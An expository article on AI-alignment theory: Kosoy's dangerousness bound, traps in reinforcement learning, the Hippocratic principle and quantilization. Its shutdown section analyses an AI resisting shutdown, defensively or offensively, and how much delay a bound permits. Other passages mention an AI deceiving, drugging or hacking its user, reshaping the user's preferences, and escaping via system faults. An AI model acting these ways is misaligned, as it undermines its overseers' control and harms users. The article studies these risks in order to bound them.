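# Dangerousness Bounds: Guaranteeing That a Learning Agent Avoids Catastrophe Without Guaranteeing That It Is Competent

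## Why low regret is not enough when mistakes cannot be undone

A dangerousness bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse things can turn out if people run a learning agent (a program that improves its choices with experience) than if they follow a known, fairly safe course of action. It does not guarantee that the agent will be useful. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed the criterion. Other researchers have pursued much the same aim by bounding either the probability that an agent does something unprecedented or the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe.

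All of this work responds to a gap in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The theory's standard measure of success is regret, and many theorems show that particular algorithms keep regret low. But Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most of these theorems assume either that no mistake is irreversible or that the agent can start afresh at regular intervals. Both assumptions fail in tasks such as surgery, where some mistakes are permanent and the surgeon cannot start over.

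### Agents, environments and regret

An agent acts in an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The simplest formal model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, and transition probabilities T(t | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state t after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent has seen so far.

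To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole future of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Kosoy uses the normalised discounted value

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps the score between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 the agent in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead, and letting γ approach 1 represents an agent that plans for an ever longer future.

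Regret is the expected utility of a comparison policy minus the expected utility of the agent:

Reg(π) = EU(π*) − EU(π).

Here π is the agent's policy and π* is usually the optimal policy for the environment, the one that a planner who knew the environment from the start would choose. In this theory, an agent learns its environment if its normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. When rewards are undiscounted and the run lasts T steps, the corresponding requirement is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

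The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent, one that reasons by updating probabilities, begins with a prior: a list of hypotheses about the environment, each with a positive weight. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write the resulting prediction as a weighted mixture,

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

in which ν runs over the hypotheses and the weights w(ν) add up to at most 1. They also assume that the true environment μ is on the list, so that w(μ) > 0. This assumption goes by the name of realizability. It is a strong one for an agent in the real world, since the world is larger than any agent's description of it, and a theorem that rests on realizability gives no assurance where the assumption fails.

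A baseline policy is a known, fairly safe way of behaving, such as doing nothing unusual, that we can compare the agent against. A mentor, which Kosoy's papers call an advisor, is a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask to choose an action. Designers can program a baseline in from the start, but a mentor has to be available when the agent asks, like a doctor overseeing a surgical robot.

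### Two worlds that look alike until it is too late

Kosoy's paper contains a small example in which no algorithm can do well. The agent starts in state s₁, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and it has two actions, a and b. It does not know which of two possible worlds it is in. In the first world, a keeps the agent in s₁, while b sends it to a state s₂, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

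In either world the optimal policy earns 1 at every step, so its utility is 1. Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is b. In the first world, an agent that starts with b earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterward, so its utility is 1 − γ, which is γ less than optimal. The agent's regret in that world is therefore at least γp. In the second world the fatal first action is a, which the agent takes with probability 1 − p, so its regret is at least γ(1 − p). These two lower bounds add up to γ, so the larger is at least γ/2 for any p. For a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1, this is almost half of the maximum utility.

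An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action, then keeps repeating that action if it survives, has a regret of exactly γ/2 in both worlds. An agent that always starts with a has a regret of zero in one world and γ in the other. More experience does not help, because the agent can only tell the two worlds apart by taking an action that may be fatal. A longer run does not help either. With γ = 0.99, the unavoidable loss in the worse world is about 50 of the 100 units of discounted future reward, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 500 of 1,000.

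Realizability holds here, because a prior that gives each world a weight of one half contains the truth. Yet the agent loses half the value on average, even if its reasoning is flawless. A better-informed prior would reduce this average loss. If the designers have good grounds for putting 99 per cent on the first world, the agent will play a, and its expected regret under that prior falls to γ/100. But this improvement is an average over worlds, and if the designers are wrong and the agent is in the second world, it loses everything.

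State s₂ is called a trap in the literature, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. Kosoy formalises this using the best value the agent can still obtain after each action, in the limit as γ approaches 1. An action is safe if no other action available in that state has a higher limiting value. By this definition, an ordinary blunder such as a fifty-step detour is not a trap. The normalised loss from it is roughly (1 − γ) times a constant that depends on the MDP, so it shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, while the loss from a trap does not shrink.

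*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) presents essentially the same example, called "Heaven or Hell". An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so either ignoring it or trying it could be a grave mistake.

A second difficulty is that regret can be the same for a safe agent and one that risks catastrophe. Suppose the example has a third action that, in both worlds, takes the agent to a waiting room. The waiting room gives a reward of ½ per step, the agent can stay there as long as it likes, and a and b have the same effects there as in s₁. An agent that goes in and stays has a utility of (1 − γ) + γ/2, and hence a regret of γ/2 in both worlds. The agent that tosses a coin has the same regret, but it has an even chance of destroying everything, while the waiting agent is certain to survive with mediocre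 performance. If somebody later finds out which action is right, the waiting agent can still use the information, but half the time the coin-tossing agent cannot. Kosoy's S-dangerousness, which compares an agent with a safe baseline, can distinguish the two.

### How most theorems avoid the problem

Since no guarantee is possible in the two-world example, every theorem about low regret has to exclude it somehow, most directly by assuming that there are no traps. Many papers require the MDP to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Ergodicity is a closely related assumption. Under such an assumption, the agent loses only time by exploring. Results about how hard learning can be often assume this too. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound by pairing two environments much as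 Kosoy does, but both are communicating. An algorithm whose expected regret in one of them stays below a quarter of the T steps must lose at least a constant multiple of BSA in the other, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and B is a further parameter of the problem. The loss from a wrong guess therefore depends on the size of the problem, whereas in Kosoy's pair it is a fixed share of all future reward.

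Episodic learning allows traps but makes them temporary, because the agent returns to the start after each episode of, say, H steps. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must find out which of its d − 1 opening actions are valid. An invalid action sends it to a "cemetery" state, where it collects no reward until the next episode and so loses H, the reward of one episode. The accompanying theorem shows that, in the worst case, any algorithm has an expected regret over T episodes of at least (H/4) · min(T, d − 1). With forty opening actions and plenty of episodes, the agent must therefore expect about ten visits to the cemetery in the worst case. That is acceptable for a program learning a video game, but not if each visit means a wrecked spacecraft, which is one of Kosoy's own examples.

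Episodic regret can also be defined without a physical reset. Each episode's regret is then the difference between the agent's performance in that episode and that of an optimal policy starting from the same state. Entering a trap adds at most one episode's worth of regret, because the optimal policy also starts every later episode in the trap. Plaut and colleagues describe the general pattern as defining regret relative to prior errors, meaning that the comparison ignores the better states the reference policy would have reached if it had acted from the beginning.

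Kosoy concludes that the usual guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept numerous fatal mistakes during training, and that algorithms with sublinear regret in the episodic sense over sufficiently general classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter. The theorems are still correct and can be useful, since much learning takes place in simulators, where the agent really can be reset easily. But this is not enough when the simulator fails to reproduce relevant details of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that no controlled training setting contained, and the assumption that errors are recoverable is no longer justified there.

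One can also give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe. Some work on constrained MDPs, for instance, gives the agent the exact safety constraint in advance, so it knows which actions are catastrophic. In the two-world example, this amounts to telling the agent which world it is in.

### Why eventual optimality is also too much to ask

Low regret may be too ambitious a demand, and a more modest standard of learning might leave room for caution. The natural candidate is asymptotic optimality, which *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies in environments that need not be MDPs. These environments can depend on the entire history of the interaction, provided only that some computer program can calculate their behaviour.

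V*(h) is the best value obtainable after a history h, and V^π(h) is the value the agent's policy π obtains after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time goes to zero. Both values start from the history the agent actually has, so past errors don't count against it. This makes asymptotic optimality far weaker than sublinear regret. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it trivially, because no policy could do better from there. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), a description of a software demonstration of such agents, recommends skepticism about asymptotic optimality.

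Even a careful agent cannot meet the standard without harm, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their central lemma, Try Everything, is that if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, respond to it infinitely many times by following any given computable course of action for any given number of steps m.

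The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent follows some course of action, for the full m steps, only n − 1 times and then never again. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has done it n times, and that pays the maximal reward forever after. This second environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes the n-th attempt, and as such its experience in the two environments is identical and it behaves identically in both. In the second environment it keeps passing up a reward of 1 forever, the gap between its value and the best value does not go to zero, and so it was not asymptotically optimal after all. (The published proof handles the case m = 1 first and then extends it to longer sequences by induction.)

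The argument needs one assumption about the real environment, which is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The paper calls this assumption No Heaven. Without it, an agent that already received nearly maximal rewards would have nothing to gain from further exploration and could stop. The assumption appears mild, and Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything in this sense even where the assumption fails.

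The theorem about destruction follows quickly. If opportunities to cause some event, such as the agent's destruction, keep recurring, and each has at least some fixed probability ε > 0 of causing it, the agent takes such opportunities infinitely often. After k attempts, the probability that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero. With probability 1, then, either the event happens or the opportunities eventually stop. For the weaker, averaged form of optimality, Cohen and colleagues prove the same result, except that the opportunities may become too rare to make up a positive fraction of the time instead of stopping entirely.

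If the agent stops having opportunities to destroy itself, Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot reach its own destruction must have lost a great deal of ordinary capacity. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital from whom the staff withhold even a pen. This half of the result is looser than the other, and they concede that "incapacitated" hardly suits a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. The theorem also applies over infinite time and does not specify when the destruction comes. The result depends on how broad the guarantee is. An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to take seriously the environment in which the ninth leap from a cliff, unlike the previous eight, leads to heaven. The theorem does not apply to an agent designed to neglect that possibility, but such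 an agent no longer has the guarantee.

AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues use a toy calculation to show how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the prior gives probability ½ to the hypothesis that this time never comes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and receives 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent does not try it again.

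This is reasonable behaviour, but it does not guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior. If its prior makes the cliff look promising, it will jump. They hold that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety without some form of external guidance. The two-world example supports them, at least for agents without decisive prior knowledge. An agent can rely on the waiting room only if its designers already know that waiting is safe.

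### Two separate demands

We can therefore separate two things people want from a learning agent: competence, meaning that it eventually earns nearly as much as it could have, and avoidance of catastrophe, meaning that it does not cause an irreparable loss on the way. In a world with traps, low regret measured from the beginning requires both, and is sometimes attainable with a mentor's help. But an agent can avoid catastrophe without being competent, as the agent in the waiting room does.

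Plaut and colleagues require sublinear regret when the goal is high reward, but subconstant regret when the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Subconstant regret means that total regret goes to zero as the run gets longer. This stronger condition is needed because a small average loss per step can still come from one fatal accident. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024), had already obtained near-zero regret with a sublinear number of queries to the mentor. Such results make it plausible that one can treat safety as a separate goal. It remains to be seen whether one can state the safety requirement without presupposing a competent agent, and then guarantee it for an agent that does something more useful than wait.

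## Comparing the agent with a safe baseline: Kosoy's dangerousness

Kosoy proposed the dangerousness bound in a comment on an internet forum before March 2021, when she published a revised version. The comment is a few paragraphs long and gives a definition with informal arguments for it, but no theorem. The idea grew out of her work on dialogic reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI system asks a user questions to learn what the user believes and wants.

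### The regret bound that leaves a gap

In this scheme the user has beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and about what is worth having, since people can be unsure of their own preferences. Kosoy calls the policy with the highest expected utility under a given set of such beliefs the subjectively optimal policy. The agent's subjective regret is how far its expected utility, calculated with the same beliefs, falls short of that policy's.

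Kosoy's first candidate for a formal definition of alignment is a guarantee that subjective regret stays low, which she calls a realizable misalignment bound. The agent has to learn the user's beliefs, and Kosoy thinks the criterion is correct if one of the agent's hypotheses describes those beliefs accurately (realizability).

But a person's beliefs may be too complex for the agent to model. Realizability then fails, and the regret bound guarantees nothing. This is worrying because the agent may still have learned part of what the user thinks and be able to act on that part very effectively. For example, an agent in charge of a power grid might correctly learn that its user wants lower bills, but have hypotheses too crude to represent what the user believes about hospitals. Kosoy is concerned about an intermediate range of ability, in which an agent is strong enough to do catastrophic damage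 but too weak to work out that the user would object. She describes the misalignment bound as "not robust to scaling down", because an agent that would be safe with more capability can be dangerous with less.

Her remedy is to add a second criterion that must hold alongside the first. In every world that satisfies some basic assumptions, the agent must not fail catastrophically, whether or not it can model the user. Her examples of these assumptions are that the baseline policy is fairly safe, that most questions are fairly safe to ask, and that human beliefs do not change too fast. She does not require the agent to approach optimal performance in all of these worlds, because that would conflict with the no-free-lunch principle that no learner can do well in every possible world.

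### The definition

To make "not fail catastrophically" precise, Kosoy picks a possible event S that the agent would be able to observe. S could be the arrival of a better AI system, an instruction from the user, or noon on a certain day. She then defines two auxiliary policies.

The first, π_base→S, follows the baseline policy until S happens and then switches to the subjectively optimal policy. The second, π_learn→S, follows the learning agent until S happens and then makes the same switch. The S-dangerousness of the agent is the difference between their expected utilities:

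D_S = EU(π_base→S) − EU(π_learn→S).

If D_S is zero or negative, running the agent until S does at least as well as running the baseline until S. If D_S is positive, running the agent does worse by that amount. Kosoy also calls this quantity S-incorrigibility, for reasons related to shutting an agent down.

A dangerousness bound guarantees that D_S ≤ ε for every event S and in every world that meets the basic assumptions, where ε is a small number. Covering every event and every such world matters because an agent that meets the bound for most choices of S can still do permanent damage, and an agent that is safe on average over worlds can still be disastrous in the actual one.

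Kosoy's comment doesn't specify whose probabilities are used to calculate the expected utilities. They are presumably the user's, since the switch is to the *subjectively* optimal policy. Kosoy includes the user's beliefs in the description of each world. If so, the user of an agent with low dangerousness has little reason, given those beliefs, to regret running it. But low dangerousness offers less protection against harms that the user's beliefs misjudge.

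### Why the event S is needed

Kosoy argues that comparing the agent directly with the baseline is not enough, because this would allow the agent to leave the present undamaged while permanently destroying opportunities that a future, better AI could have used.

Suppose that a run lasts one unit of time and that the baseline earns 0.5 per unit of time. An optimal successor could earn 0.9 per unit of time if put in charge. The agent earns 0.55, but its first action irreversibly caps all later earnings at that rate, no matter who is in charge. Compared directly, the agent looks better than the baseline, with a dangerousness of 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05.

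Now let S be the arrival of the successor halfway through. Half a unit of baseline behaviour followed by half a unit of optimal behaviour gives a total of 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. The agent also hands over to the successor at half time, but the best total the successor can still reach is 0.55. The dangerousness is therefore 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, and the agent fails any reasonable bound.

The result depends on when S happens, as the following figures for the same example show.

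| Share of the run before S | Baseline, then optimal | Agent, then optimal | S-dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 87.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| S never happens | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

If the successor arrives in the last eighth of the run, the agent's modest extra earnings outweigh the lost opportunity. The agent would pass a test that used only such late events, so the bound has to cover all S, including events whose timing nobody can predict. The bound still includes the direct comparison, since S may be an event that never occurs.

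Even this strict condition allows worthwhile investments, which lower earnings at first but raise them later. Suppose instead that earning at a rate of 0.9 requires half a unit of time in preparation, during which the rate is only 0.3, and that the agent starts preparing at once. If S happens at half time, the agent has earned 0.15 and the optimal policy can earn 0.45 in the time that remains, for a total of 0.60. The baseline has earned 0.25, but the optimal policy that takes over from it has too little time left to benefit from preparing and can earn only another 0.25. The dangerousness is therefore 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. Because the optimal policy takes over in both cases, the dangerousness reflects the future earnings the agent has made possible as well as any it has destroyed.

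### Adding up the damage action by action

Kosoy remarks that, for a user whose preferences and beliefs are consistent over time, S-dangerousness equals an expected sum of Bellman errors over the time before S. A Bellman error is the loss from a single action, relative to a policy that takes over afterwards, which here is π_base→S.

Let V(h) be the expected utility if the history so far is h and the agent follows π_base→S from then on. Let Q(h, a) be the expected utility if the agent first takes action a and only then goes over to π_base→S. The Bellman error of the action is V(h) − Q(h, a), which is positive if the action is worse than what the baseline would have done. The claim is that

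D_S = E[ Σ (V(h_t) − Q(h_t, a_t)) ],

where the sum runs over all steps t before S and the expectation is over the histories that the learning agent produces.

The standard argument uses a series of hybrid policies, in which the learning agent acts for the first k steps and π_base→S takes over from there, with the switch at S applying throughout. With k = 0 the hybrid is π_base→S, and as k grows without limit it becomes π_learn→S. Going from k to k + 1 changes one action, and the expected loss from this change is exactly the Bellman error of that action. If S has already happened by step k, the change makes no difference because both hybrids are following the same optimal policy. When we add up all the changes, the intermediate hybrids cancel and only the first and last remain.

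In the example with S at half time, the position is worth 0.70 before the agent's first action. After the cap is in place, the baseline would still earn 0.25 by half time, but the successor would earn only 0.275 afterwards. The position is then worth 0.525, so the first action has a Bellman error of 0.175. The agent's later actions up to half time earn 0.025 more than the baseline's would have, which counts as a total error of −0.025. The sum is 0.15, as before. This calculation identifies the action that caused the damage, whereas the overall comparison shows only that the agent did damage somewhere.

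Kosoy also uses the sum to handle users who change their minds. Real users do this, often in ways that do not look like rational updating on evidence, and then no single set of beliefs and preferences can be used to calculate expected utility for the whole run. She models such a user as a series of players in a game, one for each possible history, each with its own reward function and beliefs. For the misalignment bound, she defines regret as a sum of Bellman errors relative to an equilibrium of this game, counting only the players whose histories actually occur. For dangerousness, she proposes keeping the sum of Bellman errors before S but calculating each term with the user's preferences and beliefs at that moment.

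This matters for persuasion. Suppose the agent talks a user who loves her garden into preferring concrete, then paves the garden over. The term for the persuasion uses the preferences she had when it began, so an action that leads to a paved garden counts as a loss even though she ends up preferring concrete. In the game behind the misalignment bound, Kosoy likewise distinguishes a user who learns more about what she wants from a user whose wants change. The equilibrium policy has an incentive to encourage the learning and avoid the change. If the user expects her beliefs to become more accurate, the policy also has an incentive to keep itself able to act on those beliefs later.

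The extension has a drawback that Kosoy does not discuss. When each term uses a different standard, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the sum is not the difference between two expected utilities. We can still require the sum to be small, but this no longer implies that the user is about as well off as under the baseline according to any one set of beliefs.

### Responses to a shutdown attempt

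The name S-incorrigibility comes from corrigibility, the property of an AI system that does not resist its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Kosoy illustrates the connection with a user who tries to shut the agent down. The agent can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to the user that makes the user stop trying. The baseline policy is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown.

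Suppose the user believes that the world will earn 0.9 per unit of time once the agent is off and a replacement is running, and 0.55 as long as the agent stays on. The shutdown request comes at the start of a run lasting one unit of time, and S never happens. If the agent holds out for 1 per cent of the run and then complies, its dangerousness is 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035. If it holds out for half of the run, its dangerousness is 0.175. If it resists offensively and permanently prevents shutdown, its dangerousness is 0.35 plus whatever the user loses from the attack itself. A bound of 0.01 would permit a delay of almost 3 per cent of the run and rule out longer delays and offensive resistance.

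Kosoy concludes only that an agent with low dangerousness may resist defensively for a short period at most, and then complies. She thinks this is still much better than what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) offers. CIRL is a well-known model in which a human and a machine share the human's goals but only the human knows them. In her view, CIRL guarantees nothing if realizability fails. Even when realizability holds, nobody had obtained general guarantees for CIRL, and perhaps nobody can, because the machine may not have enough information.

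The argument depends on the user's beliefs. If the user believes that the shutdown would be a mistake, the agent incurs no dangerousness for resisting it. This may be a strength, since an accidental button press need not count as a decision. But it also means that the protection can fail if the agent misjudges what the user believes.

### Whether this is attainable utility preservation

Another participant in the forum discussion thought the proposal was close or even identical to attainable utility preservation (AUP), for which he had made similar arguments. AUP is a method for reducing an agent's side effects. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's main reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue various other goals, compared with doing nothing.

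The dangerousness bound and AUP both compare the agent with something close to inaction, and both treat lost options as a harm even if nobody has yet tried to use them. But Kosoy replied that they are different types of thing. The dangerousness bound is a condition that an algorithm can satisfy or fail, while AUP is a heuristic for modifying Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Having low regret with respect to the AUP reward would be a condition of the same type, but she maintained that it would be a very different one.

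The AUP penalty depends on auxiliary goals that need not include anything the user cares about, and in its usual form it applies to gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. S-dangerousness depends on the user's utility, and a gain in that utility lowers it. An agent that builds a useful factory may therefore incur a large AUP penalty but have negative dangerousness. However, a designer can program the AUP penalty today, while nobody can calculate S-dangerousness without knowing what the user believes and what an optimal policy would do.

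In the same exchange, Kosoy added that her main reason for the proposal was to formalise the requirement that running the AI should not make things worse than leaving it off. She had mentioned corrigibility to help readers who knew the term.

### Whether an agent can meet the bound and still be useful

An agent can always keep its dangerousness at zero by doing exactly what the baseline does, so Kosoy's main question is whether an agent can satisfy the dangerousness bound for all S while also keeping a reasonable misalignment bound.

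She argues that this is possible. She treats the user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. The agent draws questions at random from some fixed distribution, predicts the user's answers, and then asks the questions to check its predictions. If the predictions keep succeeding, the agent has learned something about the user's beliefs that does not depend on any prior, which statisticians call a frequentist guarantee. For instance, if the agent's method of prediction is wrong on at least 1 per cent of the questions in the distribution, its chance of getting 300 independently drawn questions right in a row is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This holds however complicated the user is and however the agent arrived at its method, so long as the method stays fixed during the test.

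The agent then takes only actions that this tested information shows to be safe. If the user is too complex for the agent to model, realizability fails, and the agent may never find a method that passes the test. It will then have no effective strategy, and the user will lose the benefits of the agent, but the agent can still keep the user safe by following the baseline.

The argument is plausible, but the guarantee covers only questions drawn from the chosen distribution. An agent that searches through many possible actions for one that looks safe and profitable will ask questions that are far from random. If its method is wrong about one question in a thousand, the search may well lead to that question, because an action whose danger the agent overlooks can look unusually attractive. A proof would have to show that the test covers the questions the agent actually relies on, and Kosoy's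 sketch does not show this.

She does address another weakness, which is that the argument assumes the user's answers come from a mapping that changes only slowly. She concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since people may answer the same two ordinary questions differently depending on which comes first. She responds that such a user's beliefs are incoherent and have several equally plausible interpretations, and that learning any one of them should be good enough for the agent. The model would have to become more general, but she does not expect the learning problem to become much harder.

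The most serious objection is Kosoy's own. A user's first answer to a difficult question is often not the answer the user would give after hearing the other side, so debate may be necessary. In a debate, one AI system argues for an answer, another tries to rebut it, and a human judges. If debate is necessary, the agent has to know that the user would say yes when asked whether a plan is safe, and would still say yes after hearing any rebuttal.

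The agent can verify the first of these by asking. It cannot verify the second, because the number of possible rebuttals is astronomically large and a single good one is enough to change the answer. Random sampling does not help. If one rebuttal in a billion would persuade the user, the chance of finding one among 300 random rebuttals is about 0.00003 per cent, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the plan had survived. Kosoy says that one cannot prove a negative, at least not empirically and in the worst case. She concludes that the dangerousness bound seems infeasible if debate is a necessary part of dialogic reinforcement learning. The agent can still follow the baseline, so this presumably means that no agent can meet the bound while also acting usefully on what it has learned from the user.

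She does not say which of the two arguments is right. That depends on whether there are enough valuable actions whose safety the user can judge without hearing from the other side. There may be many in routine work, but this is much less clear for tasks that call for an AI more capable than its user.

### Untrusted heuristics and checkable certificates

If the bound is attainable, it could be used to show that a system is safe without proving that it is competent, which Kosoy regards as one of the bound's main attractions. Most of the methods that make AI systems capable are heuristics that work, though nobody can prove much about them. Showing that a system will be good at pursuing the user's goals requires the misalignment bound, and hence a theory of why the heuristics work. Low dangerousness is enough to show that the system almost certainly won't cause catastrophic damage, and establishing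 it may not require understanding the heuristics at all.

In this proposal, the heuristic part of the system must supply a formal certificate with each action it proposes. A separate program checks the certificate, and the system carries out the action only if the check succeeds. We then need to trust only the checker, not whatever proposed the action or produced the certificate. Checking a proof is mechanical and does not require AI, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity.

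Writing dangerousness as a sum of Bellman errors suggests what a certificate might contain, although Kosoy does not discuss this. Since the dangerousness of a whole run is the expected sum of the errors of its actions, it would be enough to certify a limit on each action's error. If the overall bound is 0.01 and the agent acts 10,000 times before S, an average error of one millionth per action stays within it. The certificates would have to hold for every S. Their premises about the user's beliefs would have to come from the tested predictions, and even a valid proof would give no protection if those premises were false. All the difficulties about feasibility therefore apply here too.

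No certificate in the scheme covers the danger that the untrusted computation could affect the world by routes other than the actions it officially proposes, for example by exploiting a fault in the operating system of the machine it runs on. Kosoy uses the term "non-Cartesian daemon" for a harmful agent that arises inside the computation and uses such routes. Her proposed defence is Turing reinforcement learning, in which a relatively simple core agent decides which programs to run on a more powerful computer, the "envelope". If the core has low dangerousness and is too weak to create a superhuman daemon without the envelope, it should avoid running programs that would produce a non-Cartesian daemon. Elsewhere she has suggested running the system under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they stay encrypted. This is extremely slow, and for now it shows at most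 that the problem is solvable in principle.

### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a related criterion called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. She motivates it with a choice between running a Hippocratic AI that you already have and continuing to think about other designs. Running the AI is at least as good from your point of view, because thinking about other designs is something you could have done alone.

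The formal setting is one in which the user and the AI share the same input and output channels, like two people with one keyboard, and the AI decides at each moment which of them has control. The AI has a prior ζ over possible worlds υ. Let T be an event that marks the time at which we measure the outcome and that is certain to happen sooner or later under any policy. V_υ(T) is the value, from the user's point of view in world υ, of the situation after T. The principle requires that, for every T,

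E_υ∼ζ[ (E_user[V_υ(T)] − E_AI[V_υ(T)])⁺ ] ≤ ε,

where E_user is the expectation if the user acts alone, E_AI is the expectation if the AI is running, and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Kosoy describes this as similar to the dangerousness bound, but the baseline is now the user's behaviour, which the AI has to learn, instead of a policy that the designers specify. T takes over the role of S, because an AI that destroys future opportunities reduces the user's valuation of the situation at some T. The formula no longer includes the subjectively optimal policy.

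The earlier bound also had to hold separately in every world that met the basic assumptions, while the new one limits an average over the AI's prior. This average is stricter than an ordinary one because it takes the positive part of the loss in each world, so gains in one world can't offset losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the AI improves matters by 0.3 in one and worsens them by 0.1 in the other. An ordinary average gives a net gain of 0.1. Kosoy's formula counts the gain as zero and gives a loss of 0.05, which violates a bound of 0.01. But an AI that causes a total loss of 1 in a world with a prior weight of 0.005 satisfies the same bound, and a world with no weight in the prior doesn't count at all. In this respect the later principle is weaker, and it relies more heavily on the prior, which was the weak point of the misalignment bound.

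The restatement adds a sketch of a protocol that would satisfy it without simply leaving everything to the user. Kosoy calls this protocol Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user is working on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against hostile AI. At every moment the user reports a timeline, which gives the probabilities of success and of failure by various future times if the user carries on alone. The AI learns to predict both what the user would do and what they would report.

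An AI that maximised the reported probability of success could raise it by deceiving or drugging the user, or by hacking the input channel. Kosoy counts all such corruption as failure of the task and uses quantilization to limit it. A quantilizer ranks the things the user might do, weights each by how likely the user is to do it, and picks at random from the top fraction φ instead of choosing the best option it can find. If the user alone would bring about some bad outcome with probability p, the quantilizer brings it about with probability at most p/φ, however highly it ranks that outcome.

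Suppose the user reports a 1 per cent chance of failing within the next hour and a 20 per cent chance of eventually succeeding. Since corruption counts as failure, the user acting alone has at most a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in that hour. If the AI takes over for the hour and picks from the top fifth, the risk is at most five times as high, or 5 per cent. Suppose that, when there has been no corruption, the user's reported chance of success at the end of the hour averages 30 per cent. If those reports are accurate, the true chance of success is at least 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5 per cent, which is provably better than the user's original 20 per cent.

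This works only over short periods. The same user expects to fail eventually with a probability of 80 per cent, and dividing 0.8 by one fifth gives a bound of 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. People mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at, so quantilizing the user's entire plan would give no assurance. But they rarely expect to fail within the hour. The AI therefore makes one short manoeuvre, then gets a new report while the user is still probably uncorrupted, before considering another manoeuvre.

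One objection in the discussion that followed was that the AI can only make progress through situations the user recognises as good, whereas a chess program beats people partly by playing moves they would judge to be bad. Kosoy accepted that her AI would play worse than an unconstrained one and might not be able to compete with it, though it might still be good enough. She added that users can sometimes evaluate a move without understanding it. For example, a player who knows that a move comes from an exhaustive search of the game has good reason to trust it.

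The same critic argued that quantilization becomes less safe when an AI uses it repeatedly, because an AI with a distant goal can approach that goal through a series of steps that each look normal. Kosoy replied that her protocol has no such goal, because each manoeuvre aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre. The critic accepted this but observed that the protocol then relies heavily on the evaluations. That seems right, since the calculation loses its basis if the user is badly calibrated about the danger of the next hour.

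Another doubt concerns the AI's predictions. To outperform a user writing an essay on a hard problem, the AI would have to anticipate ideas the user has not had yet. A commentator on Kosoy's work suspected that only a system that actively searches for good ideas could do this, and that such a system might acquire aims of its own. In that case, nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for it before solving the problem of those aims. Kosoy agreed that this kind of learning is necessary and said her Turing reinforcement learning was an attempt to formalise it. She also compared her approach to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack without listing any of them, as long as its mathematical assumptions hold. The comparison is a fair defence of the method, but no such proofs exist yet for AI systems of the relevant kind.

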